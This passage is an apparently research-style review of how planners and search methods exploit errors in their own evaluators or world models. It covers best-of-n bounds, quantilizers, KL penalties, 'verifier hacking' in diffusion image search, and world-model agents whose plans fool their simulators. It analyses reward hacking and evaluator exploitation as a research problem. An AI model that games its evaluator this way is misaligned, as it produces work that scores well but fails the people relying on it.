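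Fujimoto and colleagues reduced the overestimation by training two critics and using the lower of their two estimates as the target for both. This helps when the critics make different mistakes. But both learn from the same stored experience, and if it contains no Liemonds, both may overrate them. The method can also make the estimates too low, as *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proposed a new training target for the same problem.

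### Why the planner would overlook what the evaluator misjudges

Even if the evaluator overrates Liemonds, no harm follows as long as the planner never proposes them. The argument for a shared model therefore depends on the planner failing to think of the same things the evaluator misjudges. There is a reason to expect some overlap, because things missing from the training data are both harder to think of and harder to judge.

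*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports such an overlap in MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to search for good moves. The researchers trained 30 copies on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' predicted rewards with the real ones. The models became less accurate as the behaviour being evaluated differed more from the behaviour that produced their training data. The policy prior reduced the problem by directing the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate.

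This is good evidence for the statistical argument, but the prior's protection weakens as the search gets longer. MuZero chooses which action to explore next by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value. For an action that the search hasn't yet tried, the bonus is

c × (prior probability of the action) × √(number of simulations so far),

where c itself grows slowly. With the settings that He and colleagues give, an action with a prior probability of one in a thousand has a bonus of about 0.013 after a hundred simulations, 0.17 after ten thousand and 5.2 after a million. A long enough search will try actions that the prior considers very unlikely, and the value estimates then decide whether it pursues them.

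Training can also remove the overlap. MuZero's prior is trained to predict which actions the search explores most, so if the search keeps favouring an overrated action, the prior learns to propose it. In a game, the real score can correct this. But an agent that has finished training and scores its own results may count every Liemond as a success.

The overlap is also likely to be better for some blind spots than for others. In a discussion of Turner's essays, one commenter distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar situation. The first would arise only through random sampling or a deliberate search for adversarial inputs, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes people into liking to kick puppies. The second is absent from the training data but strongly implied by it, such as a series of videos that teach knitting, or the avocado chairs that an image generator could draw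 without having seen one.

A planner that stays close to what it has learned will probably never propose the flashing lights. But Liemonds, like the avocado chairs, are new combinations of familiar things. A planner that has learned what diamonds look like and how people make cheap crystals can combine the two. People want a general planner because it can make new combinations, so they can't count on it to miss the ones its evaluator misjudges. The evaluator would have to generalise at least as well as the planner, and learning from the same data doesn't guarantee that.

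### Self-deception and misaligned values

Turner and Shah had already disagreed about whose standard a plan should meet, and the Liemond case raises the same question. The agent might make Liemonds because it believes they are diamonds, which is an error by its own standard, or it might know what they are and value them just as much. One way to find out is to convince the agent that its products are Liemonds. It will change its plan if it was mistaken and carry on if it values Liemonds.

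Foster accepted that an agent can be mistaken in this way. In his exchange with Shah, he described an adversary who tricks a diamond-seeking agent into making cubic zirconia, a common imitation. He called this a failure of capability, because the agent is still trying to make diamonds and has reason to become harder to trick.

Shah worried that training could instill the wrong value. Suppose the trainers reward an agent whenever it thinks "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", because in training such thoughts did lead to diamonds. Shah suggested that the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Even a perfectly accurate world model wouldn't prevent this, because the agent has made no false prediction.

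Reflection, as Turner describes it, can lead an agent to avoid searches that would deceive it about diamonds. But an agent that values Liemonds (look-alike diamonds) predicts that the Liemond plan will produce a large pile of them, so it approves the plan.

The same gap appears in Turner's exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares (2022) predicted that an agent trained in Turner's way would probably fill the universe with something that isn't actually diamond. Turner asked why the part of the agent that values diamonds wouldn't reject such a plan, since it doesn't lead to actual diamonds. That is a good reply if this part of the agent can tell the difference, but in the Liemond case it can't or doesn't.

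Turner has also argued that a difference in values isn't an instance of the optimizer's curse. If Turner likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks that Turner would overrate. He is right about the child's motives, and many differences in values are as harmless as this one. The Liemond case is worse because the fakes take fewer resources to make than diamonds, so an agent with limited resources makes fewer diamonds the more efficiently it pursues its own values.

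Some cases fall between a mistake and a difference in values. Shah imagined an agent with fleets of diamond factories that finds a way to save energy by allowing a few impurities. It doesn't know how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond, and even a saving of 0.001% matters at that scale, so it reflects on what it means by "diamond". Shah argued that the agent's search for efficiency has put pressure on its concept of a diamond, which it must now work to defend, much as it would have to defend an evaluator. Knowing the stones' exact composition wouldn't settle the question, because the agent hasn't yet decided what to count as a diamond.

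## Choosing the best of many generated images

In the exchange about look-alike diamonds, Foster offered a bet about a program that generates pictures of faces and a face classifier that a specially made picture could fool. The program generates 10,000 images, and the classifier scores them all. Foster bet that the five highest-scoring images would all show faces, even though some possible images without a face would score far higher. A good generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking image, so the classifier rarely scores a strange one.

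DaemonicSigil expected Foster to win, but replied that 10,000 images is not many. Choosing the best one applies about 13 bits of selection, and keeping the best five applies about 11. The method is safe only if finding an image that fools the classifier takes more bits than that. DaemonicSigil conceded that it might take so many that the problem never arises in practice, but expected adversarial images if someone trained the generator to raise the classifier's score.

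The bet's generator and classifier are separate models and may have been trained on different data. The bet therefore tests whether on-distribution proposals avoid an evaluator's blind spots, but it can't show whether sharing a model helps.

### How rare a fooling image has to be

Let e be the share of the generator's images that fool the classifier, and suppose that each of them outscores every real face. Best-of-n then returns a fooling image whenever at least one turns up in the n draws. The probability of that is

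1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most ne.

| Share of fooling images | Chance of choosing one from 10,000 images | Chance of choosing at least one in 100 such choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

The last column matters more for an agent that plans all day. If one image in a million fools the evaluator, a single choice is fairly safe, but a hundred choices involve a million draws, and the agent will more likely than not act on at least one fooling image.

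Foster would also prove little by winning. If one in 10,000 images fooled the evaluator, he would still win 37% of the time because none of those images would come up. With 95% confidence, one win rules out only the possibility that more than about 3 in 10,000 images fool the evaluator.

All this assumes the worst case, in which a fooling image always outscores every real face. If fooling images and real faces had the same distribution of scores, selection would not favour fooling images, and best-of-n would return one with probability e for any n.

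### Caps on selection

The bound ne holds for any scores. Best-of-n can return an image only if one of the n draws produced it, so it is at most n times as likely to return a given image, or kind of image, as a single draw from the generator is to produce it.

Researchers more often measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and average over the outputs of the new distribution. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let u be the fraction of the generator's images that a given image outscores. The winner of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the chance of an image at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the winners is

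log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, that is 8.2 for 10,000 images, or about 12 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, which at most doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and, as Beirami and colleagues point out, extends it to outputs that vary continuously, such as a diffusion model's images.

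A limit on KL divergence protects less than a limit on n, because the divergence is an average. Suppose again that one image in a million fools the evaluator. Best-of-10,000, which has a divergence of 8.2, returns such an image about 1% of the time. Another search method with the same divergence could return one 64% of the time, if it raised only the probability of fooling images and kept the relative probabilities of all other images the same.

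Jessica Taylor designed an agent around the stronger kind of limit. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, states that picking from the top 10% leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% to at most 100 times, because no action becomes more than 10 or 100 times as likely as before. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

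Picking one of Foster's five images at random is roughly the same as quantilizing with the top 0.05%, which makes any image at most 2,000 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single random draw from the generator. The chance of picking an image that fools the classifier is then at most 0.2% if one in a million generated images does so, and at most 20% if one in 10,000 does.

MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Picking from the top 10% of actions can make an action ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and these factors can multiply when the agent chooses repeatedly. A harm that takes twenty such steps to bring about can therefore become 10²⁰ times as likely.

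### The tilted distribution

Instead of capping selection, designers often subtract a penalty for drift from the score. Write p for the generator's distribution, q for the distribution they want to find, and U for the score divided by the strength of the penalty. The aim is to make

(average of U under q) − KL(q‖p)

as large as possible. Beirami and colleagues describe a long list of methods for adjusting language models as attempts to solve this problem. The solution is the tilted distribution

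p\*(x) = p(x) exp(U(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get U(x) = log(p\*(x)/p(x)) + log Z. Substituting this for U in the quantity above turns it into

log Z − KL(q‖p\*).

Since log Z does not depend on q and a KL divergence is never negative, the best possible q is p\*, which makes the divergence zero. The diamond-making agent sampled from a distribution of this kind once its formula accounted for how likely a course of events was, given what it had learned.

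Sampling from p\* differs from taking the highest-scoring image because rarity still lowers an image's probability under p\*. If one image in a million is a fooling one, fooling images make up more than half of the samples only if they score higher than ordinary ones by more than log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 units of U. A search for the highest score would return a fooling image however rare it was and however small its advantage.

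Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it makes a fooling image at most n times as likely, no matter how far its score exceeds the others. Under the tilted distribution, by contrast, a large enough scoring error makes a fooling image likely, however rare it was before tilting.

Weakening the penalty has the same effect as magnifying every score, including the errors. *DeRaDiff* (2026) compares versions of the image generator SDXL trained to raise a score under penalties of different strengths. It treats the version with a penalty of 2,000 as healthy and describes those with penalties of 750, 500 and 250 as mildly, moderately and severely "reward hacked". The symptoms are drastic changes in contrast, vividness and colour. Lowering the penalty from 2,000 to 250 makes U eight times as large.

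### When errors are heavy-tailed

How well a KL penalty works depends on how the evaluator's largest errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true value plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which is true of a power law but not a bell curve.

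They prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. It does this by producing extreme scores slightly more often. For example, if an error exceeds t with probability 1/t², errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. Making them occur 1% of the time raises the average score by more than 10 at a divergence of 0.08. Making errors above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by more than 10, at a divergence of only 0.00015.

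The same trick fails with an exponential tail, where an error exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Making errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 10.

When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, a model can therefore get an enormous score and be no more useful than the one it started from. If both are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no ceiling, then true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues find a similar difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for a search that keeps any output scoring above a threshold. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to where it began. This result is relevant to best-of-n, which acts much like a threshold that rises with n.

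These results show that harmful models exist, but training may not produce one. The extreme case cannot occur when the score has an upper bound, as a classifier's probability does, but an image that fools the classifier can still get the highest score. Kwa and colleagues' favourable result requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are.

To find out which case is realistic, they examined two reward models, which are evaluators for text. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. For one of the models, scores for 30,000 strings of random words or word fragments were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take a divergence of 13 and would raise the average score by about 0.02. Language reward models of this kind thus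 seem to be light-tailed, at least as far into the tail as these tests reached.

### Searching over a generator's starting noise

Experiments can measure how often a real search picks bad images. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a search similar to Foster's in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. In their procedure, the starting noise determines the finished image, so choosing the best of many starting noises means choosing the best of many images.

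Their main experiment used FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, on 200 prompts. For each prompt, the search generated 96 images and kept the one with the highest score, which is 6.6 bits of selection. The researchers compared four ways of scoring images. One predicts how people would rate an image's looks, CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences, and the fourth averages an image's rank on the other three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, then graded the chosen images out of 100.

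| Evaluator used in the search | Looks | Match with prompt | ImageReward | Outside grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Looks | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Match with prompt | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Every search raised the outside grade. But searching for better-looking images made them match the prompt slightly less well, and searching for a closer match made the images look slightly worse. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking", using "verifier" to mean an evaluator. On a second set of prompts, which tested whether objects had the right properties, searching for better-looking images lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58.

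The evaluator that scores appearance ignores the prompt, so the image it scores highest is sometimes attractive but slightly wrong for the prompt. This is a mild form of fooling the evaluator. Ma and colleagues argue that the harm stays small because the search leaves the generator unchanged, so each chosen image is still one that the generator would naturally produce.

But the chosen images can be unusual as a group. In an earlier experiment with images of particular object classes, the team kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently. The kept images were more recognisable but too similar, because the classifier scored each one separately, without measuring variety.

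Ma and colleagues thought random search settles quickly on an evaluator's biases because it searches so widely, so they also tried more cautious methods. One starts from a single noise sample, tries a few similar ones, moves to the best of them and repeats. As intended, these methods raised the evaluator's score less. But the outside grader rated random search higher with all four evaluators, so most of the gain the cautious methods gave up seems to have been real image quality.

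A small study of infrared images supports the same conclusion. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025) chose the best of 12 generated images with an evaluator they had adapted to infrared. This reduced the statistical distance between generated and real images from 74.6 to 66.7, while the neighbour-by-neighbour method reduced it to 69.2.

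Twelve or 96 images is still far fewer than 10,000. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, ran larger searches with a generator that builds each image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. They first generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and found that the best score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, for all three evaluators that Ma and colleagues had used. If the evaluators' errors followed a power law, the best score would eventually rise much faster, so this is some evidence that errors in image evaluators have light tails too. It is little evidence about images that fool the evaluator but are too rare to appear among 500.

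They then compared random search with beam search, which selects at every stage. At its largest setting, beam search keeps three unfinished images, tries ten continuations of each, scores the results and keeps the best three. Selection accumulates over the 13 stages, as it does in Turner's loop of small modifications, and could in principle exceed 40 bits, compared with 8.6 bits for choosing the best of 390 finished images.

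When the searches optimised the score for looks, random search over 390 images raised it from 6.06 to 7.19, and beam search raised it to 7.75. Both lowered the match with the prompt from 0.71 to 0.67. On ImageReward, random search did slightly worse than no search, and beam search did about the same as no search. Beam search, the stronger method, therefore exploited the evaluator's known weakness no more than random search did, which favours Foster's view. Beam search adds selection, but every continuation it considers is still a sample from the generator.

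The same experiments show that an evaluator can miss on-distribution errors. When ImageReward chose among 195 images, the score for placing objects correctly, such as a giraffe on the right, barely moved, from 0.26 to 0.27. When a larger model that can reason about pictures and text made the choice, the score reached 0.36. The generator was therefore producing more correct layouts than ImageReward picked out, and generating more images does not help when the evaluator can't tell left from right.

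### Following the evaluator's gradient

A search can also adjust the starting noise by following the evaluator's gradient. The generator still produces the image, but the noise is no longer a random draw, so this is free optimisation through a generator.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), a leading method of this kind. They asked for a picture of a fly and had DNO optimise its looks. The image scored highly but did not show a fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, DNO produced almost black pictures, and a white cat specified in the prompt disappeared.

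DNO penalises noise that doesn't look random. Zhai and colleagues argue that this can't be enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. They prove that keeping two noises close does not keep the resulting distributions of images close. Their method adds a penalty that approximates the KL divergence between the images before and after optimisation. It reaches lower scores than DNO, but human judges preferred it in 80% of comparisons with methods such as DNO.

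*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes a less obvious failure. As DNO runs longer, it adds unnatural patterns to finely textured parts of the image, and these raise the score. Both papers propose rivals to DNO and illustrate its failures with selected pictures, so they are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen.

These results qualify the premise of Foster's bet. A generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking image, but there are exceptions, and following a gradient can reach them even if random draws practically never would.

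Some methods use gradients but still try to sample from the tilted distribution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, try to sample images in proportion to p(x)f(x)^λ, where f is the evaluator's score and λ sets its influence, which is the tilted distribution with U = λ log f. Plain gradient steps tend to produce adversarial images, so the method alternates them with steps that add noise and have the diffusion model remove it, which pulls the image back towards what the model has learned. The paper proves that, in the limit of many small steps, the combination becomes a standard procedure for sampling from the tilted distribution.

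In practice the correction is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used one classifier's gradient to steer images towards a chosen class, generated eight candidates and kept the best. A third classifier recognised the intended class in 35.8% of the chosen images when the classifier that had steered them also picked the best, and in 49.2% when a different classifier picked. With only two candidates the gap was much smaller, at 25.6% and 29.7%.

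The first classifier had helped to shape the candidate images, so some of them scored well because of its errors, which it couldn't detect when selecting among them. The second classifier made different errors. In this system, using the same model to steer and evaluate the proposals did harm, and using a separate evaluator reduced that harm.

An evaluator can also share a model with the generator. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes one that uses a diffusion model's internal features to score images. It combines results from the same image with several amounts of noise added, which makes the score more stable. To test the effect of sharing directly, one could run the same search against this evaluator and against an equally accurate one that doesn't share the generator's model, then count how many images fool each one.

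### Fooling images within a generator's range

An evaluator can also be wrong about images that look natural. Researchers look for such images by searching a generator's latent space, the set of compact codes from which it produces images. They start with the code of an image that a classifier labels correctly and adjust that code until the classifier mislabels the new image. Because the new code is close to the original, the new image should still look like an ordinary example of its class.

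*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports such images for every dataset it covers. For one dataset, made up of letters in different fonts, the researchers knew exactly which codes produce which letters, and the fooling images were plainly variations of the original letter that the dataset could have contained. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) also reports that small changes in latent space can flip a classifier's answer without altering the image's appearance much.

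So blind spots exist on-distribution, and staying within a generator's range doesn't guarantee accurate scores. But the 2018 paper reports that these images were "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary adversarial images, which are made by changing pixels directly and almost always fall outside the range of natural images. That supports the weaker claim that blind spots are less common on-distribution.

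On-distribution errors may also be less serious. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), a search of latent space found images that fooled a classifier, but they tended to look ambiguous to people too. Misreading a numeral halfway between a 4 and a 9 is an understandable mistake, and an evaluator that slightly overrates a borderline plan does limited damage. By contrast, anyone who visited the house by the runway would know at once that its score was wrong.

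Most of these searches used gradients, so they show that fooling images exist but not how often a generator would produce them by chance, which is e in the best-of-n formula. To show with 95% confidence that this frequency is below one in a million, someone would have to draw about three million images and find no fooling ones. If fooling images outscore all others, a person would need to check only the few highest-scoring images.

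## Game agents and robots that search inside their own learned simulators

In most of the image experiments, one network made the pictures and another scored them. Some game agents and robots use a single learned simulator for both search and scoring. The planner tries out actions in the simulator, and a plan's score is how well it turns out there. These planners often still find plans that fool the evaluator, so sharing a world model is not enough to prevent the problem.

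### Monsters that never fire

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room. The agent can only dodge, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

One network learned to compress each frame from 10,000 recorded games of random play into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. The second network served as a copy of the game. A small controller with 1,088 parameters learned to play entirely inside this copy, through an evolutionary method that favours controllers with high scores.

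In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

The controller could read the simulator's hidden state, the numbers the network uses to keep track of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later retelling, argues that this gave the agent more to exploit. But in a car-racing experiment, where the controller trained in the real game, the same access raised its average score from 632 to 906. Reading the hidden state thus helped the agent play well when the real game supplied the score and cheat when the simulator did. Shah had accepted that an evaluator can learn more about a planner when they share a model,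 but the planner can also learn more about the evaluator.

Ha and Schmidhuber made cheating harder by adding randomness. Their simulator predicts several possible next moments, each with a probability, and a temperature setting controls how random its choice among them is. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. The table shows the average survival time of controllers trained at each temperature. A player who moves at random survives for about 210 steps in the real game.

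| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, no simulated monster fires whatever the controller does, because the simulator never switches to the less likely course of events in which a fireball forms. The controller's failure there isn't really cheating, since it doesn't have to search for a blind spot to avoid fireballs.

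Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes tricks less reliable, because a trick that needs the simulator in a precise state will often fail if the next state is partly random. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game becomes so hard that the controller learns less from it, although its scores in the real game also vary less.

Someone who saw only the simulator's scores would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, but the controller trained at that setting did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game.

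### A planner that attacks its own model

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning with a learned model as an agent's adversarial attack on that model. One of its examples is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, where the task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below a limit.

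Researchers trained a network on about half a million steps of a reactor running under conventional controllers. They then made 10,000 gradient updates to a 30-hour schedule of valve settings to improve the predicted result. The final schedule changed the valves abruptly, and when the researchers ran it, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction and the pressure exceeded its limit. The failure is hard to blame on scarce data or a difficult task, since the network had plenty of records and only three valves to learn about.

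Their remedy uses a second network, called a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove random noise from recorded stretches of operation. It changes a familiar stretch very little and an unfamiliar one more. The planner then maximises

predicted return − α × (size of the denoiser's correction)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The idea comes from a result about ideal denoisers. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², the best possible correction to a stretch x is

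σ² × (gradient of log p(x)),

where p(x) is how common x is among the noisy records. The correction therefore points towards more typical ways of running the reactor. Boney and colleagues use the penalty as a practical substitute for adding α log p(x) to the predicted return. A planner with that objective would look for the peak of a tilted distribution like the one described for image generators, though it wouldn't sample from it.

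With the penalty, the reactor reached its target in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controllers, and stayed close to the network's predictions.

The team also tested simulated bodies. On a pole-balancing cart with only one control, the planner didn't exploit the model, and the penalty made little difference. On a two-legged runner with six joints, the penalty raised the average return from 10,955 to 12,967 when the planner used the cross-entropy method. A gradient planner failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. A plan with more controls can go wrong in more ways, and a planner that follows gradients finds those ways efficiently.

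In a separate experiment, the runner learned from scratch and could run after a few episodes, but it stopped improving after about ten. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration, since the penalty discourages anything unfamiliar. They also suggest that a planner could exploit errors in whatever network measures familiarity. They expect their denoiser to avoid this problem because it learns the gradient of log p directly, but that expectation is based on the denoiser's design, and a stronger search might still find its weak points.

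### How a latent world model plans

Many current systems plan in a latent space, meaning that they predict compact descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. The planner gets a picture of the present and a picture of the goal, and proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder turns both pictures into lists of numbers, z and z_goal.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on to the end of the sequence.
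4. The cost of the sequence is the squared distance between the final predicted state and z_goal.
5. The planner changes the actions to lower the cost, then goes back to step 3.

These systems have no separate evaluator network. The world model supplies both lists of numbers, and the score is just the distance between them.

A planner can carry out step 5 by following the gradient of the cost or by using the cross-entropy method, introduced earlier, which needs no gradient. A typical setting for the cross-entropy method is 30 rounds of 300 sequences, where each round after the first is drawn from a bell curve fitted to the best 30 sequences of the previous round. Keeping a tenth of the candidates applies about 3.3 bits of selection, so 30 rounds can apply up to about 100 bits, while drawing all 9,000 sequences at once and keeping the best would apply about 13.

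### Training a world model to withstand its planner

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* examines why gradient planning does badly with DINO-WM, a world model that uses the features of a pretrained image encoder. For 50 maze problems, the researchers compared the cost predicted by the model with the true cost, measured by running the plan in an exact simulation of the maze. The gradient planner kept lowering the predicted cost, while the true cost hardly improved. With the cross-entropy method, the two costs fell together.

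The researchers suggested two causes. The planner may push the model into states that were not in its training data, or the cost may rise and fall so steeply as the actions change that the planner gets stuck in poor local minima. They designed a retraining method for each.

The first, online world modeling, runs the gradient planner's proposals in the real environment and trains the world model on records of what happens. The second, adversarial world modeling, uses existing records without running new plans. It changes each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, but still trains the model to predict the recorded outcome. This flattens the cost function, so a small change to the actions no longer causes a large change in the error.

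The table gives success rates on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place (PushT), steering a ball through a maze (PointMaze), and going through a door into the next room (Wall). In all cases the planner could replan along the way.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
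| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Adversarial retraining helped on every task, and the planner took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method. Online retraining helped only in the maze, and even there it didn't narrow the gap between predicted and true cost. The researchers concluded that more data from the states the planner visits would not be enough, and that the steepness of the cost mattered more. This fits the earlier point that step-by-step improvement depends on the slope of the error as well as its size.

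Some results were worse after retraining. In the paper's first version, from December 2025, the researchers also tried a network that suggests a starting plan. With that network and replanning, online retraining lowered success from 54% to 46% in the maze and from 32% to 22% on Wall. Adversarial retraining raised the cross-entropy method's average error from 0.22 to 0.28 on a task that involves pushing small particles into a target shape. But on longer maze problems, online retraining had the highest success rate, at 96%, compared with 88% for adversarial retraining and 70% for the original model.

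### More search, worse plans

The cross-entropy method looked safe in the maze, where the researchers found that predicted cost closely matched true cost, but the maze is one of the easiest cases. Tian and colleagues ran the same method on other tasks and executed the plan it ranked best after every round of search. On Wall, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, even as the predicted cost kept falling.

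They measured the adversarial rate, the share of solved problems that the final plan fails, for three released world models and two planners. The second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also draws many action sequences but averages them, giving more weight to those that score better.

| Task | World model | Cross-entropy method | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
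| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | LeWM | 47% | not tested |
| Cube (a robot arm moving a cube) | LeWM | 16% | 17% |
| TwoRoom (similar to Wall) | LeWM | 7% | 7% |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% | not tested |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |

In seven of the thirteen combinations, the planner loses at least 14% of the problems it had solved, and in the other six it loses at most 8%. The rate also differs between world models on the same task. It varies too much for either "search fools the model" or "search is safe" to be a good general summary.

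In every lost problem where the researchers could compare the two plans (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the model gave the failing plan a lower cost than the working plan it replaced, so the losses were not just bad luck late in the search.

To see how this happens, they executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared predicted with true costs. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44% was at round 20. By then the obviously bad plans were gone, and the planner was choosing among the rest largely by the model's errors. This is the optimizer's curse again, made worse because each round starts from the previous round's winners.

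On Wall, the researchers also found the error that the planner was exploiting. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels record only one. The model learned both, so it predicts that the agent's position will change by half the true amount. The planner then chooses actions that are too large, and the agent overshoots. With corrected labels, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%.

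The model had passed the usual test, which measures prediction error on data held out from training, because those data contained the same mistake. The holiday planner that learned from families who called damp houses charming has the same problem, since its judgments agree with records that are wrong.

### Why sharing the model doesn't protect these planners

A latent world model of this kind learns how likely each next state is, given a state and an action, but not how likely the actions are. It can't mark a strange sequence of actions as improbable, so the search can leave the training data without penalty. This is free optimisation, arrangement (c) in the earlier list. The statistical argument assumes that proposals come from a learned distribution of plans, which these systems lack. Diffusion planners have one because they learn to generate whole sequences of states and actions.

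Restricting individual actions isn't enough to prevent adversarial plans. When Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range seen in training, the adversarial rate on Wall fell only from 52% to 37%. On Cube it stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. A plan can be unlikely even if every step is common, so a useful limit has to cover sequences.

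Checking whether the predicted outcome looks familiar doesn't help much either, because the planner has already adjusted the plan until its predicted outcome looks like the goal, and the goal is a familiar kind of scene. On Wall, for all but one adversarial plan, the predicted outcome was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Tian and colleagues tried to separate plans that work from plans that fail using several scores based on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

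Better average prediction also doesn't guarantee better plans. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) altered about 1% of the parameters in a world model for balancing a pole on a cart, searching for changes that would make the planner perform worse without making the model's predictions less accurate on recorded data. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's prediction score improved slightly. Training wouldn't normally aim for such a model, but the experiment shows that a good prediction score doesn't prove a model is safe to search.

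The game program MuZero guides its search with a policy prior, a learned distribution over actions. Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero performed substantially better throughout training with search than with the prior alone. The search was therefore useful even while staying fairly close to actions that were likely under the prior, but they note that part of the gain may come from MuZero's separate value estimates.

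These robot planners are also weak evidence about the reflective argument, because they never choose how to search. The cross-entropy method runs 30 rounds regardless of its past success. An agent that knew how success rises and falls on Wall would stop after about 11 rounds. Tian and colleagues simulated this by choosing the stopping point on a separate set of problems. This raised success from 39% to 56% on Wall and from 64% to 68% on Cube, but did not raise it on TwoRoom. Stopping early can therefore help, but it also gives up whatever a longer search could find with a better score.

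### Checking a plan against its own prediction

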